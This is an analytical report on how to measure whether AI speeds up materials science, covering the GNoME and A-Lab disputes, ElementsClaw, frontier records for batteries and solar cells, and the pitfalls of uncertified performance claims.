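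On a graph of energy against composition, the lines connecting the lowest-energy compounds form a lower boundary called the convex hull. A compound's energy above the hull is its height above that boundary. For example, if the hull is at −0.5 eV per atom at the composition A₃B, a compound with that composition at −0.4 eV per atom is 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. "Predicted stable" normally means on the hull, where this value is zero, or very close to it.

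The hull includes only compounds that someone has calculated. Suppose a later search finds A₂B at −0.9. A mixture of A and A₂B with the same overall composition as A₃B has an energy of −0.675, so A₃B at −0.6 is no longer stable. New calculations alone can therefore reduce a count of stable materials.

A compound on the hull may also be impossible to make. The energies usually come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics, and describe a perfect crystal at absolute zero. In a hot furnace, a different arrangement of the atoms may be more stable, or the reaction may stop before the compound forms. Conversely, a material above the hull can persist. Diamond has slightly more energy than graphite at ordinary pressure, yet it lasts indefinitely. Researchers therefore often include candidates slightly above the hull, and the cutoff they choose changes the count.

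### From 2.2 million predictions to a few dozen powders

In November 2023 Google DeepMind published the results of GNoME, a system that proposes crystals and estimates their energies. It had predicted up to 2.2 million new stable inorganic crystals (Leeman et al., 2024). These were stable relative to the hull as it stood before the search, but many were unstable relative to other new crystals. After DeepMind updated the hull, about 381,000 were left. DeepMind also reported that other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, which is evidence that the method can find real crystals but not that GNoME helped anyone make them.

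Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists, replied in the journal *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful, and noted that thousands of the listed compositions contain rare radioactive elements, which have few practical uses. Their objection is to the value of the listed materials, and it would hold even if every energy in the list were correct.

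The same week, a Berkeley group led by Gerbrand Ceder described the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory that mixes, heats and analyzes powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) reported that in 17 days the lab had made 41 of the 58 novel compounds it attempted. The targets came from calculations by DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database.

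The dispute that followed was about how the A-Lab identified what it had made. It shone X-rays on each powder, and software compared the resulting pattern of peaks with the pattern expected for the target. This method can fail when two metals in a crystal can swap places. The calculations assume an ordered crystal, in which each metal has its own sites, but in real samples the metals are often scattered over the sites at random. The ordered and disordered versions can produce nearly identical patterns, and the disordered version may have been in the literature for decades. Leeman et al. re-examined the data and concluded that about two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known disordered compounds, and that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

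Ceder had already answered an earlier version of this criticism. According to Chemistry World, he wrote that a person could no doubt analyze the samples better, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. More than a year after publication, the team issued an *Author Correction*. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalyzed the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. Reviewers checked the new analysis. The team also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The corrected result of 36 compounds from 57 targets is still good for a test of automated synthesis, but the number of new materials could be anywhere from zero to 36, depending on how one judges the disordered ones.

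*Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ElementsClaw, a system for finding superconductors, which are materials that carry current without resistance below a certain temperature. ElementsClaw uses a language model to search the literature and to run specialized models that predict the properties of crystals.

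ElementsClaw first screened 72,000 crystals from existing databases and found 1,524 with a predicted superconducting temperature above 4 kelvins (K). Published experiments had already tested 543 of these and found that 158 were superconductors and 385 were not. The first model was therefore right in only 29% of the tested cases, but in 72% of those where it predicted a temperature above 15 K. The team used the 543 cases to train a second model and ran both models on 2.4 million crystals. This took 28 hours of computing time on a graphics processor and produced 68,000 "high-confidence" candidates. That is 34 times the number of superconductors with ordered crystal structures in SuperCon, the standard database, which has accumulated about 2,000 over decades.

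The team then made seven of the compounds that ElementsClaw had picked at various stages. Six were superconductors, with transition temperatures between about 2.5 and 6.5 K. The seventh, Zr₂VRe₃, formed as intended but did not superconduct properly, which Li and colleagues attribute to magnetism, which their calculations leave out. They also tried to make HfZrRe, which ElementsClaw had rejected because it was more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, and it separated into a mixture, as expected. Another experiment showed that GNoME had listed Zr₄VRe₇ with the wrong crystal structure. The compound formed in a different, lower-energy structure that ElementsClaw had predicted.

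These results are respectable for a handful of experiments. The best of the six, Zr₃ScRe₈, is the one the team chose from the list of 68,000. But it superconducts at 6.5 K, while the models predicted more than 9 K. Ordinary niobium metal superconducts at about 9 K. At the A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, trying the whole list would take 55 years.

| | GNoME | A-Lab | ElementsClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
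| Predicted or attempted | 2.2 million, then 381,000 on the updated hull | 57 attempted | 68,000 predicted |
| Synthesized | 736 already made by others | 36 | 7, of which 6 superconduct |
| Confirmed by outsiders | the same 736 | reviewers checked the team's reanalysis; novelty disputed | none reported |
| In practical use | none reported | none reported | none reported |

### Whether a narrower count would work better

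A count of predicted materials responds to AI immediately, but it measures computing. Researchers could raise it quickly by screening more structures or accepting ones further above the hull, without improving any battery. The totals are likely to keep rising. The physicist Päivi Törmä, whose consortium also searches for superconductors, told Aalto University that machine learning may extend such screening to billions of materials.

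Counting only confirmed syntheses removes most of this inflation. The experimental part of the ICSD comes close to such a count, and it has shown no speedup so far. This count lags because someone has to make the compound, publish it and wait for the database's editors, and the A-Lab's figures took more than a year after that to settle. A robot could also inflate the count by making real but trivial variants. Li and colleagues searched for mixtures of hafnium, zirconium and rhenium in whole-number proportions that add up to 12, and 55 such mixtures contain all three metals. Each one that formed a single crystal could count as a new compound, though chemists would learn much less from the tenth than from the first.

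One could instead count new types of reactions or molecules. Grzybowski told Chemistry World that chemists report a couple of million reactions a year but discover at most a couple of thousand new reaction types, a number that has not grown exponentially. Scientists at CAS studied molecular frameworks, the rings and chains that form a molecule's skeleton, and concluded in 2019 that innovation was accelerating. Both findings can be true, so whether chemistry appears to be speeding up can depend on the category counted, even before considering any effect of AI.

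Reuse is a better sign that a compound matters. Restrepo reports that chemists very seldom use a new substance in another reaction after making it, while a few substances appear in as many as 70,000 reactions. A count of reused compounds would therefore leave out most of the growth in the Reaxys curve, and a company could not easily raise it alone. But the count would be slow to reflect new discoveries. For example, acetic anhydride, the most used starting material since 1940, took about 30 years after its first synthesis to reach the top ten.

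Analysts could shorten the wait by counting the compounds first reported in a given year that an unconnected laboratory used within five years, and comparing that count with the same count for earlier years. The result for 2026 would be available in 2031. Battery materials and catalysts are rarely ingredients in further reactions, so for them "used" would have to include building the material into a working device. CAS already records how many documents mention each substance and whether they describe its preparation or its use. It also labels uses that a patent proposes without evidence, so an analyst with a CAS license could exclude them.

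## Performance records and their physical limits

A new compound is of little use to a battery maker unless it works better than existing ones. Performance records track this improvement, which a count of new compounds does not measure. To compile a record, an analyst chooses a figure of merit, a number that sums up how well a material or device does its job, and notes the best value anyone has achieved by each year. These values form a frontier series, which for batteries goes back to 1884 and so provides a long baseline. But records improve only slightly when research speeds up. A laboratory that runs ten times as many experiments may improve its best result by less than 5%.

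### What makes a good figure of merit

A good figure of merit measures what a device does, regardless of how it works. Energy stored per kilogram, for example, can be measured for both a lead-acid battery from the 1880s and a lithium-ion battery today, so one data series can cover both. The units should also be stable over time, as kilograms are, whereas dollar figures need to be corrected for inflation. Comparisons between designs are fair only under the same test conditions, because a battery delivers less energy when it is cold or discharged quickly.

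Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, measure progress by dividing the output a user wants by what designers must give up to get it, such as volume, mass or money. Magee (2007) adds that a metric should measure technical capability and not diffusion, so sales of electric cars would not qualify. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, also want it to include the factors that affect a purchase. No single ratio can fully do this for batteries, because a car buyer cares about range, charging time, safety, lifetime and price.

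Benson and Magee then assume that performance grows exponentially:

q = q₀ × e^(k × (t − t₀))

where q is performance in year t, q₀ is performance in a reference year t₀, and k is the improvement rate. A k of 0.07 means a gain of about 7% a year.

### How fast the records have risen

The main figures for batteries are specific energy, in watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg), and energy density, in watt-hours per liter (Wh/L). A watt-hour is the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour. (Koh and Magee use the two names the other way round, and many writers call both of them energy density.)

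Koh and Magee took the highest values for batteries from successive periods between 1884 and 2005 and found that specific energy grew by 2.8% a year and energy density by 3.7%. The trend neither jumped nor flattened, even though lithium batteries overtook lead-acid ones during that time. Batteries improved slowly even compared with energy technologies in general, which improved by 3–13% a year. Information technologies improved by 19–37% a year.

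*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) reports annual improvement rates from 1.2% for hybrid corn yields to 65% for optical telecommunications. Triulzi and Magee fitted each trend only to record-breaking values and, where the series was long enough, only to years after 1976. An exponential fits most of these series well. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) had found the same for 28 technologies. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) extends the list to 1,757 technologies by inferring rates from patents. Such inferences can be far off. For example, Triulzi and Magee's patent method estimates 12.1% a year for batteries, but the measured rate was 7%.

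| Figure of merit | Pace of the record | Years of data |
|---|---|---|
| Battery specific energy (Wh/kg) | 2.8% a year | 1884–2005 |
| Battery specific energy (Wh/kg) | 7% a year | 1970–2004 |
| Battery energy density (Wh/L) | 3.7% a year | 1884–2004 |
| Permanent magnets, energy per volume | 4.8% a year | 1917–2008 |
| Superconducting transition temperature | 9.5% a year | 1970–1995 |

The table contains two baselines for the same quantity. An analyst who took 2.8% as normal for batteries and then measured 7% would have reported a 2.5-fold speedup decades before AI could have caused one. The starting point for lithium-ion cells is also uncertain. *A retrospective on lithium-ion batteries* puts Sony's first commercial cell at about 80 Wh/kg, but Frith, Lacey and Ulissi (2023) put it at 120 in *A non-academic perspective on the future of lithium-based batteries*. They put the best mass-produced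 cells of their time at 270 or more. Reaching 270 in 31 years takes growth of 4.0% a year from 80, but only 2.7% from 120.

The record transition temperature of superconductors has not risen steadily. It went from 4 K in 1911 to 23 K in 1973, a factor of about 5.5 in 62 years. In 1986 physicists discovered superconductivity in copper oxides, and by 1993 one of these had reached about 133 K at ordinary pressure, nearly another factor of six. That record stood for three decades. Some hydrogen compounds superconduct at higher temperatures, but only under more than a million atmospheres. Triulzi and Magee's estimate of 9.5% a year is based on seven data points and has the worst fit of the 30. A baseline extrapolated from 1993 at that rate would have reached about 2,300 K by 2023.

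Thermoelectric materials turn a temperature difference into electricity. Their figure of merit is

zT = S² × σ × T / κ

where S is the voltage per degree of temperature difference, σ is electrical conductivity, κ is thermal conductivity and T is absolute temperature. The best values stayed near 1 from the 1950s to the 1990s. They reached 2.6 in 2014 and 3.1 in 2021, both in tin selenide. A zT record is noisy because it combines several measurements. If S, σ and κ are each off by 5% at random, zT is off by about 12%, and researchers have disagreed about how well tin selenide conducts heat. Nor is zT proportional to what the user gets. Between 800 K and 300 K, an ideal device with a zT of 1 converts 14.5% of the heat into electricity, and one with a zT of 3 converts 26.3%. The same discovery is a tripling in one figure of merit and a gain of 1.8 times in the other.

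Catalysts have no common series of performance records that shows how the best results have improved over time. Chemists measure activity as the number of molecules that each active site converts per second, and lifetime as how long the site keeps working. A site that converts ten molecules a second and fails after 100 hours converts 3.6 million molecules in total. One that converts a single molecule a second for 5,000 hours converts 18 million, but the first site would rank higher on a list of activity records. Activity also depends on temperature and pressure, which differ from paper to paper.

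A frontier series also omits progress in technologies that trail the leader. In Koh and Magee's data, the specific energy of flywheels grew by 11% a year and that of capacitors by 15%, but neither overtook batteries, so neither affected the record for stored energy. Overtaking the leader can take decades. Magnetic disks needed more than 40 years of development to store more data per dollar than printed paper, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). AI could make a trailing battery chemistry improve several times faster without changing the overall record for years.

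### Why ten times as many experiments barely raise a record

Suppose a laboratory makes cathode materials at random. Their capacities follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 in some convenient unit. The expected best result depends on the number of experiments as follows:

| Experiments | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best capacity | Expected number of records set so far |
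|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 125 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 132 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 139 | 9.8 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 144 | 12.1 |

Going from 1,000 experiments to 10,000 raises the record by about 0.6 standard deviations, or 4.6%. The next tenfold increase adds less, because each further step up in a normal distribution is much rarer than the last.

Records also become less frequent. The hundredth experiment has a one in 100 chance of beating the previous 99, and the thousandth has a one in 1,000 chance of beating all before it. The last column adds up these chances and shows that every tenfold increase in experiments brings only about 2.3 more records. A laboratory that works at a constant pace with unchanging methods should therefore expect its record to improve more and more slowly. If a frontier series keeps growing exponentially, either effort is growing very fast or researchers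 keep finding better places to look.

AI might help with the second. Suppose a model ranks a million candidates, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with real performance. The laboratory then makes the top 1,000. The best of them should lie about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean of all candidates, compared with 3.24 for the best of 1,000 random choices. A random search would need more than 150,000 experiments to do as well. The acceleration factor is therefore above 150, but the record capacity rises by only about 10%, from 132 to 145. The tough structures show the same pattern, since they needed 18 times fewer experiments but were at most 1.2 times better.

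A new class of material can raise the record even if most samples are worse than the old ones. For example, a new class might have an average capacity of only 90 but a standard deviation of 25, in which case the best of just 100 samples should reach about 153. Copper oxides raised the superconductor record in a similar way. If an AI system found such a class, the jump in the record would be clear, but a lucky chemist could produce the same jump, so a single jump isn't enough to tell them apart.

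Measurement error adds a bias that grows with the number of experiments. If the capacity readings in the example have a random error of 5, the best reading among 1,000 will be about 136, but the true capacity of that material will average about 129. Among 10,000, the figures are 143 and 134. Picking the highest reading favors materials whose measurement error happened to be positive as well as materials that are good, so a faster laboratory that never repeats its measurements will overstate its records by more.

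### How close batteries are to a ceiling

The normal distribution has no upper end, but materials do. A gram of cathode contains a fixed amount of lithium, and once all of it can move in and out, that material can store no more charge. *Aligning academia and industry for unified battery performance metrics* gives the energy of a pair of electrode materials as

E = (C_c × C_a) / (C_c + C_a) × (V_c − V_a)

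where C_c and C_a are the charge that a gram of cathode and anode can hold, in milliamp-hours per gram (mAh/g), and V_c − V_a is the voltage between them.

For oxides of lithium with nickel, cobalt and manganese, *A forum on batteries* gives a record capacity of about 210 mAh/g and a theoretical limit of 274 mAh/g. Graphite can hold 372 mAh/g. At an assumed 3.7 volts, a 210 mAh/g cathode paired with a graphite anode would store 497 Wh/kg, counting only the weight of the two active materials. A mass-produced cell stores about 270 Wh/kg, because metal foils, electrolyte, casing and other inactive parts make up nearly half its weight. If chemists could use all 274 mAh/g of the cathode, the active materials would store 584 Wh/kg, and a cell with the same share of inactive parts would store about 317 Wh/kg.

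The ceiling for this design is therefore only about 18% above the 270 Wh/kg cell. The record would reach it in about four years at 4% growth a year, or in 17 months if growth tripled to 12%. It would then stop rising however good the AI was. The 317 Wh/kg ceiling is an estimate, and manufacturers can still raise it by trimming the inactive parts.

Near a ceiling, ordinary percentages understate progress. One alternative is to measure what share of the remaining gap each advance closes. Another is the logit scale, ln(x / (L − x)), where x is the record and L is the ceiling. Far below the ceiling, the logit rises in step with the logarithm of x, so steady exponential growth still appears as a straight line. Close to it, equal steps mean roughly equal proportional cuts in the gap. With a ceiling of 317, two invented advances look like this:

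| Record (Wh/kg) | Gain | Share of the gap closed | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | – | – | 1.75 |
| 290 | 7.4% | 43% | 2.37 |
| 302 | 4.1% | 44% | 3.00 |

Progress nearly halved from the first step to the second when measured by percentage gain, but was constant by either of the other measures. No formula can settle whether the second advance was really as hard as the first. The result also depends heavily on the ceiling, L. If the true ceiling is 330, the logit rises by 0.87 over the two steps instead of 1.25.

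Researchers disagree about how close batteries are to their physical limits. Frith and colleagues write that lithium-ion batteries with present cathodes "are reaching their theoretical performance limits". Grey and Hall (2020), in *Prospects for lithium-ion batteries and beyond*, think it unwise to assume that the limits are near, and a participant in *A forum on batteries* expected that reaching them would take another ten years of research. The participant also pointed out that only energy per kilogram and per liter have calculable limits. Gap and logit measures are therefore unavailable for cycle life, charging speed and safety.

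A new chemistry changes the ceiling. Lithium metal holds 3,860 mAh/g, about ten times as much as graphite. A lithium metal anode, at 3.8 volts and with the same share of inactive parts, raises the ceiling from 317 to about 529 Wh/kg. The 302 Wh/kg cell then falls from 95% of the ceiling to 57%, and its logit from 3.00 to 0.29, although the cell itself has not changed. Analysts can avoid this artifact by keeping a separate series for each chemistry, as Nigel (2026) does with 542 dated cells in *Cell Energy Density Roadmap to 2035*. Changes in the ceiling also explain how Koh and Magee could see individual technologies saturate while the record for a whole function, such as moving power over long distances, kept growing.

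### Trade-offs between properties

A battery can improve on one measure by getting worse on another. *科学家开发出高能量密度金属锂一次电池* (Sun Danning, 2026) describes a lithium cell from the Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics that stores more than 750 Wh/kg when discharged slowly. It delivers 656 Wh/kg when discharged in an hour, and only 447 Wh/kg at −40 °C. An outside laboratory tested the cell, but a record table that mixed these figures could still show a 68% improvement without a new battery. The cell is also not rechargeable, so it can't be compared with car batteries.

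Battery makers most often sacrifice lifetime to reach high specific energy. Frith and colleagues report that Amprius's silicon-anode cells store 360–500 Wh/kg but last between 200 and 1,200 charges. If a team worked for a decade with AI to triple the life of a 270 Wh/kg cell, the specific energy series would stay flat. Something similar may have happened with engines. Their power per dollar improved very little in 60 years, and it was the only one of Koh and Magee's measures to show clear signs of saturation. Koh and Magee suggest that manufacturers had to use their gains to improve fuel efficiency and reduce noise and emissions.

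One remedy is to record the best value among devices that meet fixed minimum requirements, such as 1,000 charges, a one-hour discharge and operation at −20 °C. The series would then exclude cells that store more energy but fail before 1,000 charges, though it would still not show improvements in lifetime, discharge speed or cold tolerance beyond the minimum.

Records for cells and materials also leave out gains from pack engineering. Lithium iron phosphate cells store less energy than nickel-rich ones, but they are safer and manufacturers can pack them more tightly. Frith and colleagues report that a newer pack design uses 64% of its volume for energy storage, compared with 35–40% for a standard pack. The same cells therefore deliver 1.6 to 1.8 times as much energy per liter of pack.

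### Selective reporting of battery results

Most battery research uses coin cells, which are the size of a shirt button. They are cheap and useful for comparing materials, but they can make a material look much better than it would be in a car. Frith and colleagues compared a typical coin cell with a lithium metal anode and the cell in a Volkswagen ID.3:

| | Laboratory coin cell | Car cell |
|---|---|---|
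| Cathode charge per square centimeter | well below 2 mAh | 5.0 mAh |
| Anode capacity relative to cathode capacity | more than 10 | 1.04 |
| Electrolyte per amp-hour | well above 30 g | 1 g |

Thin electrodes let ions reach all of the material quickly, so the cell appears to charge fast, but they store little energy relative to the weight of their metal foils. Excess electrolyte keeps the cell from drying out but adds weight. At 3.7 volts, a cell with 30 grams of electrolyte per amp-hour could store no more than 123 Wh/kg, even if everything else in it weighed nothing. Researchers can report a higher figure by leaving the electrolyte out of the weight.

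Excess lithium hides aging. Suppose each charge destroys 1% of the lithium that takes part. A cell with no excess would lose half its capacity in about 70 cycles. One with ten times the lithium it needs could run for about 900 cycles before losing any capacity, so a paper could truthfully report perfect stability over a 500-cycle test.

Johansson, Alvi and colleagues (2021) present such practices as mock advice in a peer-reviewed editorial, *Ten Ways to Fool the Masses When Presenting Battery Research*. Their tips include comparing new results with the state of the art from 2010, calculating energy from the chemical reaction alone, building several cells and reporting the one that survived, and never saying whether a figure applies to a material, a cell or a battery pack. They stress that most researchers do not set out to mislead. But a frontier series selects the highest claims, so it will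 tend to include results inflated by these practices.

Record-setting cells have much higher energy densities than commercial products. Chinese researchers reported a 711 Wh/kg cell in 2023, but Innovation Origins noted that safety and lifespan remained unsolved. By December 2024, a 400 Wh/kg lithium battery had powered a drone for three hours, according to IO+'s *Chinese researchers achieved a lithium battery with an unprecedented energy density* (2025). Space Daily's *A 2025 solid-state lithium–sulfur study hit about 505 Wh/kg* (2026) covers another laboratory cell, from Tsinghua University, at 604 Wh/kg, and warns that a car's battery pack would not reach this figure. Combining these cells with car cells in one data series would create false rises and falls.

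Some claims fail altogether. Frith and colleagues recount how General Motors nearly invested in the start-up Envia, then could not reproduce its results. They also describe a 2016 paper on a battery that supposedly stored a great deal of energy without any overall chemical reaction. Nobody had independently reproduced the result by 2023, and the papers disputing it had received far less attention than the original.

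### LK-99 and what would make a record credible

In July 2023 Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and colleagues in South Korea posted preprints about LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. They claimed that it superconducted at ordinary pressure up to about 127 °C, or 400 K. If they were right, LK-99 would have tripled a temperature record that had stood for 30 years. Their evidence included a sharp drop in electrical resistance and a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet.

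Laboratories around the world tried to make LK-99, and within weeks they had found other explanations for its apparent superconductivity. The samples contained copper sulfide, whose resistance falls sharply at about 104 °C because its crystal structure changes. Ordinary magnetism could account for the partial floating. A group at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart grew pure crystals of LK-99 and found that the crystals were insulators.

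The claim was corrected quickly because the recipe was simple and public. An analyst who recorded it the day it appeared would have added the largest jump in the superconductor record since the copper oxides, then deleted it a month later. A credible superconductor record requires a sample that has zero resistance and expels magnetic fields at the same temperature, and that is pure enough to rule out another compound as the cause of either effect.

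A report of a battery's performance should give the weight of the whole cell, the amount of electrolyte, the discharge speed, the temperature and the number of cycles. It should also say how many cells the team built and how many failed. Frith and colleagues recommend publishing raw data and a section on the limitations of each study. An outside laboratory should then test the cell, as the keepers of the solar-cell record chart already require for solar cells. Outside testing catches measurement errors, but only a second group that builds its own cell from the recipe can rule out that the first cell performed unusually well by chance.

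These checks slow the series. Refuting LK-99 took weeks, but a battery that has to survive 1,000 charges at one a day needs nearly three years of testing.

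## Datasets that track the best performance over time

Solar-cell researchers have a series of record results that goes back decades, with every record confirmed by a recognized test laboratory. An analyst could use it today to look for a speedup. Battery researchers have no comparable series. For most materials other than solar cells, results are scattered across thousands of papers, and someone would first have to compile them into a series.

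### How to build a frontier series

The analyst begins by fixing a test protocol. For rechargeable batteries, this could be the energy per kilogram of a whole cell that discharges in one hour and lasts for 1,000 charges. The analyst then collects results and dates each one by when the test took place, because the paper may appear a year or more later. The same cell may appear in a conference talk, a paper and several reviews, so the analyst keeps only the earliest report. Claims that no outside laboratory has confirmed go on a separate list, in case confirmation comes later. The record for each year is the highest accepted value up to that year, called the running maximum.

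Here is an invented example:

| Test year | Result (Wh/kg) | Decision | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 260 | accept | 260 |
| 2022 | 272 | accept | 272 |
| 2023 | 272 | reject: same cell as in 2022 | 272 |
| 2024 | 410 | set aside: unconfirmed | 272 |
| 2025 | 268 | accept, but no record | 272 |
| 2026 | 285 | accept | 285 |

The record grows by 1.9% a year. If the analyst had accepted the unconfirmed cell, the record would have appeared to grow by 9.5% a year, five times as fast. Because a running maximum cannot fall, the real advance in 2026 and any later ones would also have been missing from the record until a cell exceeded the unconfirmed value of 410.

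Waiting for an outside laboratory to confirm each result makes progress in the most recent years look slower than it was, because the laboratory might not confirm a 2026 cell until 2028. Analysts can correct for this by saving a dated copy of the series every year, then comparing 2026 as it looked at the end of 2026 with 2020 as it looked at the end of 2020.

The last step is to record how many cells researchers tested. Without that number, nobody can tell better methods from more work.

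### Why a percentile resists a false record

An analyst can track a high percentile of each year's results instead of the maximum. Suppose researchers report 200 cells in a year. The best stores 300 Wh/kg, the ninth best 277 and the tenth best, which is roughly the 95th percentile, 276. If one group then falsely claims 600 Wh/kg, the maximum doubles, but the tenth-best value only rises from 276 to 277. It would take ten such claims to make the tenth-best value itself a false one.

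A percentile also does not rise just because laboratories run more experiments of the same kind. In the earlier example of randomly made cathodes, increasing the number of experiments from 1,000 to 10,000 raised the expected record from 132 to 139, but the 95th percentile would have stayed at about 116.

A percentile depends on which results people choose to publish. If AI helped weaker groups publish results for another 200 mediocre cells, the 95th percentile would drop to about the twentieth-best cell, and the field would seem to have gone backward. A percentile can also miss a single group's breakthrough for years. Publishing the maximum, the percentile and the number of results together is safest.

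### How solar-cell records are certified

The model for this kind of dataset is the *Best Research-Cell Efficiency Chart* from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), until recently the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). It plots the highest confirmed efficiencies of about 28 types of solar cell from 1976 to the present. Efficiency is the share of the light's power that a cell turns into electricity. The chart includes only cells measured by a recognized test laboratory, at 25 °C and under a standard spectrum of light.

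A closely related list has appeared twice a year since 1993. In *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)*, Green, Dunlop and colleagues (2025) call independent measurement by a recognized test center the most important criterion for inclusion. They also set rules for a cell's area, because efficiency is calculated from the amount of light falling on that area. The smallest cell they accept is 0.05 square centimeters, or about 2.2 millimeters wide if square. Measuring each side 0.1 millimeters too short would overstate that cell's efficiency by almost 10%, but that of a 140-square-centimeter cell by less than 0.2%.

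Outside tests matter because researchers' mistakes are biased. Keith Emery, who ran NREL's testing for decades, said in a 2016 news release, republished by pvbuzz, that most measurement errors "would tend to make the efficiency higher, not lower." The test laboratories cannot enforce their rules, but according to Emery, the system works because other researchers refuse to believe a result until an independent laboratory has measured it. NREL also makes solar cells, so it kept Emery's group separate from the people who made them.

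A solar cell's certified efficiency can be lower than its laboratory peak. Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026) reports that a cell combining a perovskite layer with an organic one peaked at 28.80% in the laboratory, while its certified steady-state efficiency was 28.04%. (Perovskites are a family of crystals that absorb light well and are cheap to make.) Both figures may be correct, because peak and steady output are different quantities. But the peak is 2.7% higher than the certified figure, a difference as large as a typical year's progress in perovskite cells, so an analyst who mixed the two could easily overstate or understate progress by a year.

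Certification still leaves some uncertainty. Green and colleagues give the efficiency of the best silicon cell at the time as 27.8%, plus or minus 0.4 percentage points. Emery said in 2016 that for cells designed for concentrated sunlight, the difference between 45% and 48% efficiency was within the margin of error. Some laboratories' procedures had also produced results that were too high, so the testers wanted more than one laboratory to measure any cell above 45%.

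Certification also does not show that a cell will last. Green and colleagues mark the perovskite records they list as initial performance or note that nobody investigated stability. The cell in Xinhua's report lost 10% of its efficiency after 625 hours (26 days) of continuous light.

### Silicon, perovskite and tandem cells

pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) summarizes the latest tables, which list silicon at 28.1% efficiency and perovskite at 28.0%. Tandem cells stack two materials that absorb different colors of light. The Chinese manufacturer LONGi reached 35.5% with a perovskite layer on silicon in July 2026, according to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*.

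The certified records give these average rates of growth:

| Cell type | Period | Record | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 1999–2016 | 25.0% to 25.6% | 0.1% |
| Silicon | 2016–2026 | 25.6% to 28.1% | 0.9% |
| Perovskite | 2013–2016 | 14.3% to 21.0% | about 15% |
| Perovskite | 2016–2026 | 21.0% to 28.0% | 2.8% |
| Perovskite on silicon | 2023–2026 | 33.9% to 35.5% | 1.7% |

The record efficiency of silicon solar cells rose more than six times faster after 2016 than before, even though it was approaching the physical limit of about 29.4%. AI is unlikely to explain most of this speedup, because the company Kaneka had already reached 26.7% by 2017, which accounts for almost half of the gain. Greater research effort is a more plausible cause, since a university made the 1999 record cell and large manufacturers set the later records. If an analyst used 1999–2016 as the baseline,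 almost any later decade would look like an acceleration.

By contrast, growth in perovskite cells fell to about a fifth of its early rate once researchers had made the easy improvements. If AI tripled the current rate of 2.8%, progress would still be slower than it was in 2013–2016. Tandem cells have the most room to improve, since LONGi (2026) puts their theoretical limit at 43%. However, the LONGi record covers less than three years, and a longer series would have to include other makers' cells.

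The 28.0% perovskite record also comes from a tiny cell. Silicon's 28.1% cell has about 2,800 times the area, at 140 square centimeters. The efficiency gap is much wider for modules, the finished panels that people install. A silicon module of 1.9 square meters has reached 26.4%, according to pv magazine, but a perovskite module of 0.72 square meters has reached only 19.3%. Analysts who want to know whether research is reaching products should keep separate series for cells and modules.

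Even in a certified series, mixing measurement methods can distort the trend. The record efficiency for a silicon cell is 28.1% with a mask shading the cell's edges and 27.8% without one. In Version 66, the figures were 27.8% and 27.4%. Comparing the old unmasked figure with the new masked one would give a gain of 0.7 percentage points, about twice the real gain of 0.3 to 0.4 points.

The categories can also change. In 2024 NREL created a new group for tandems made of two different kinds of material (pv magazine USA, *NREL interactive chart of solar cell efficiency now including hybrid tandems*, 2024). Perovskite-on-silicon cells moved there from the group for emerging technologies, so the best efficiency in the emerging group fell even though no cell had become worse. NREL also began to publish the data behind the chart (Dreves, *Popular NREL Cell Efficiency Chart Now Better Presents Tandem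 Photovoltaics*, 2024), so analysts can regroup the cells themselves.

### Collections without certification

The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database is the standard collection of technology costs. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used it to compare forecasting rules on 62 technologies. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) took most of its 66 cost series from the database.

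Of the 66 series, 43 are for chemicals and none is for batteries. The chemical series are poorly suited to detecting a speedup in research today. Farmer and Lafond explain that they stop abruptly because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Their median length is only 14 years. Oil prices soared the year after the book appeared, so the data come from a time when the industry's raw materials were unusually cheap. The ammonia series, for example, shows costs falling by about 7% a year over 13 years, but that rate does not establish what was normal in 2020.

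Some technologies also seem to appear twice. Farmer and Lafond removed series that were too similar, but their list still has two for low-density polyethylene, a common plastic, with costs falling by about 10% a year in one and 8% in the other. The two magnesium series differ more: costs fell by 4% a year over 40 years in one and almost didn't change over 19 years in the other. Farmer and Lafond chose series mainly by availability, and they write that dropping every questionable one would leave them with little data.

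Most of Triulzi and Magee's 30 performance series were compiled in a similar way, by searching scientific articles, magazines and industry reports for any technology with a long enough record. This approach is reasonable for comparing technologies that improve at very different rates, but less suitable for detecting a change within one technology, because a series may switch from one kind of source to another just when researchers start using AI.

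Three databases of published measurements are closer to materials research. Starrydata, a Japanese project, covers tens of thousands of samples, most of them thermoelectric materials. Its contributors extract data by tracing the curves in published graphs. An analyst can catch some of their errors by recalculating the figure of merit, zT, from a sample's other properties and discarding samples whose recalculated and recorded values disagree. This check would not catch errors in the laboratory's original measurements of those properties.

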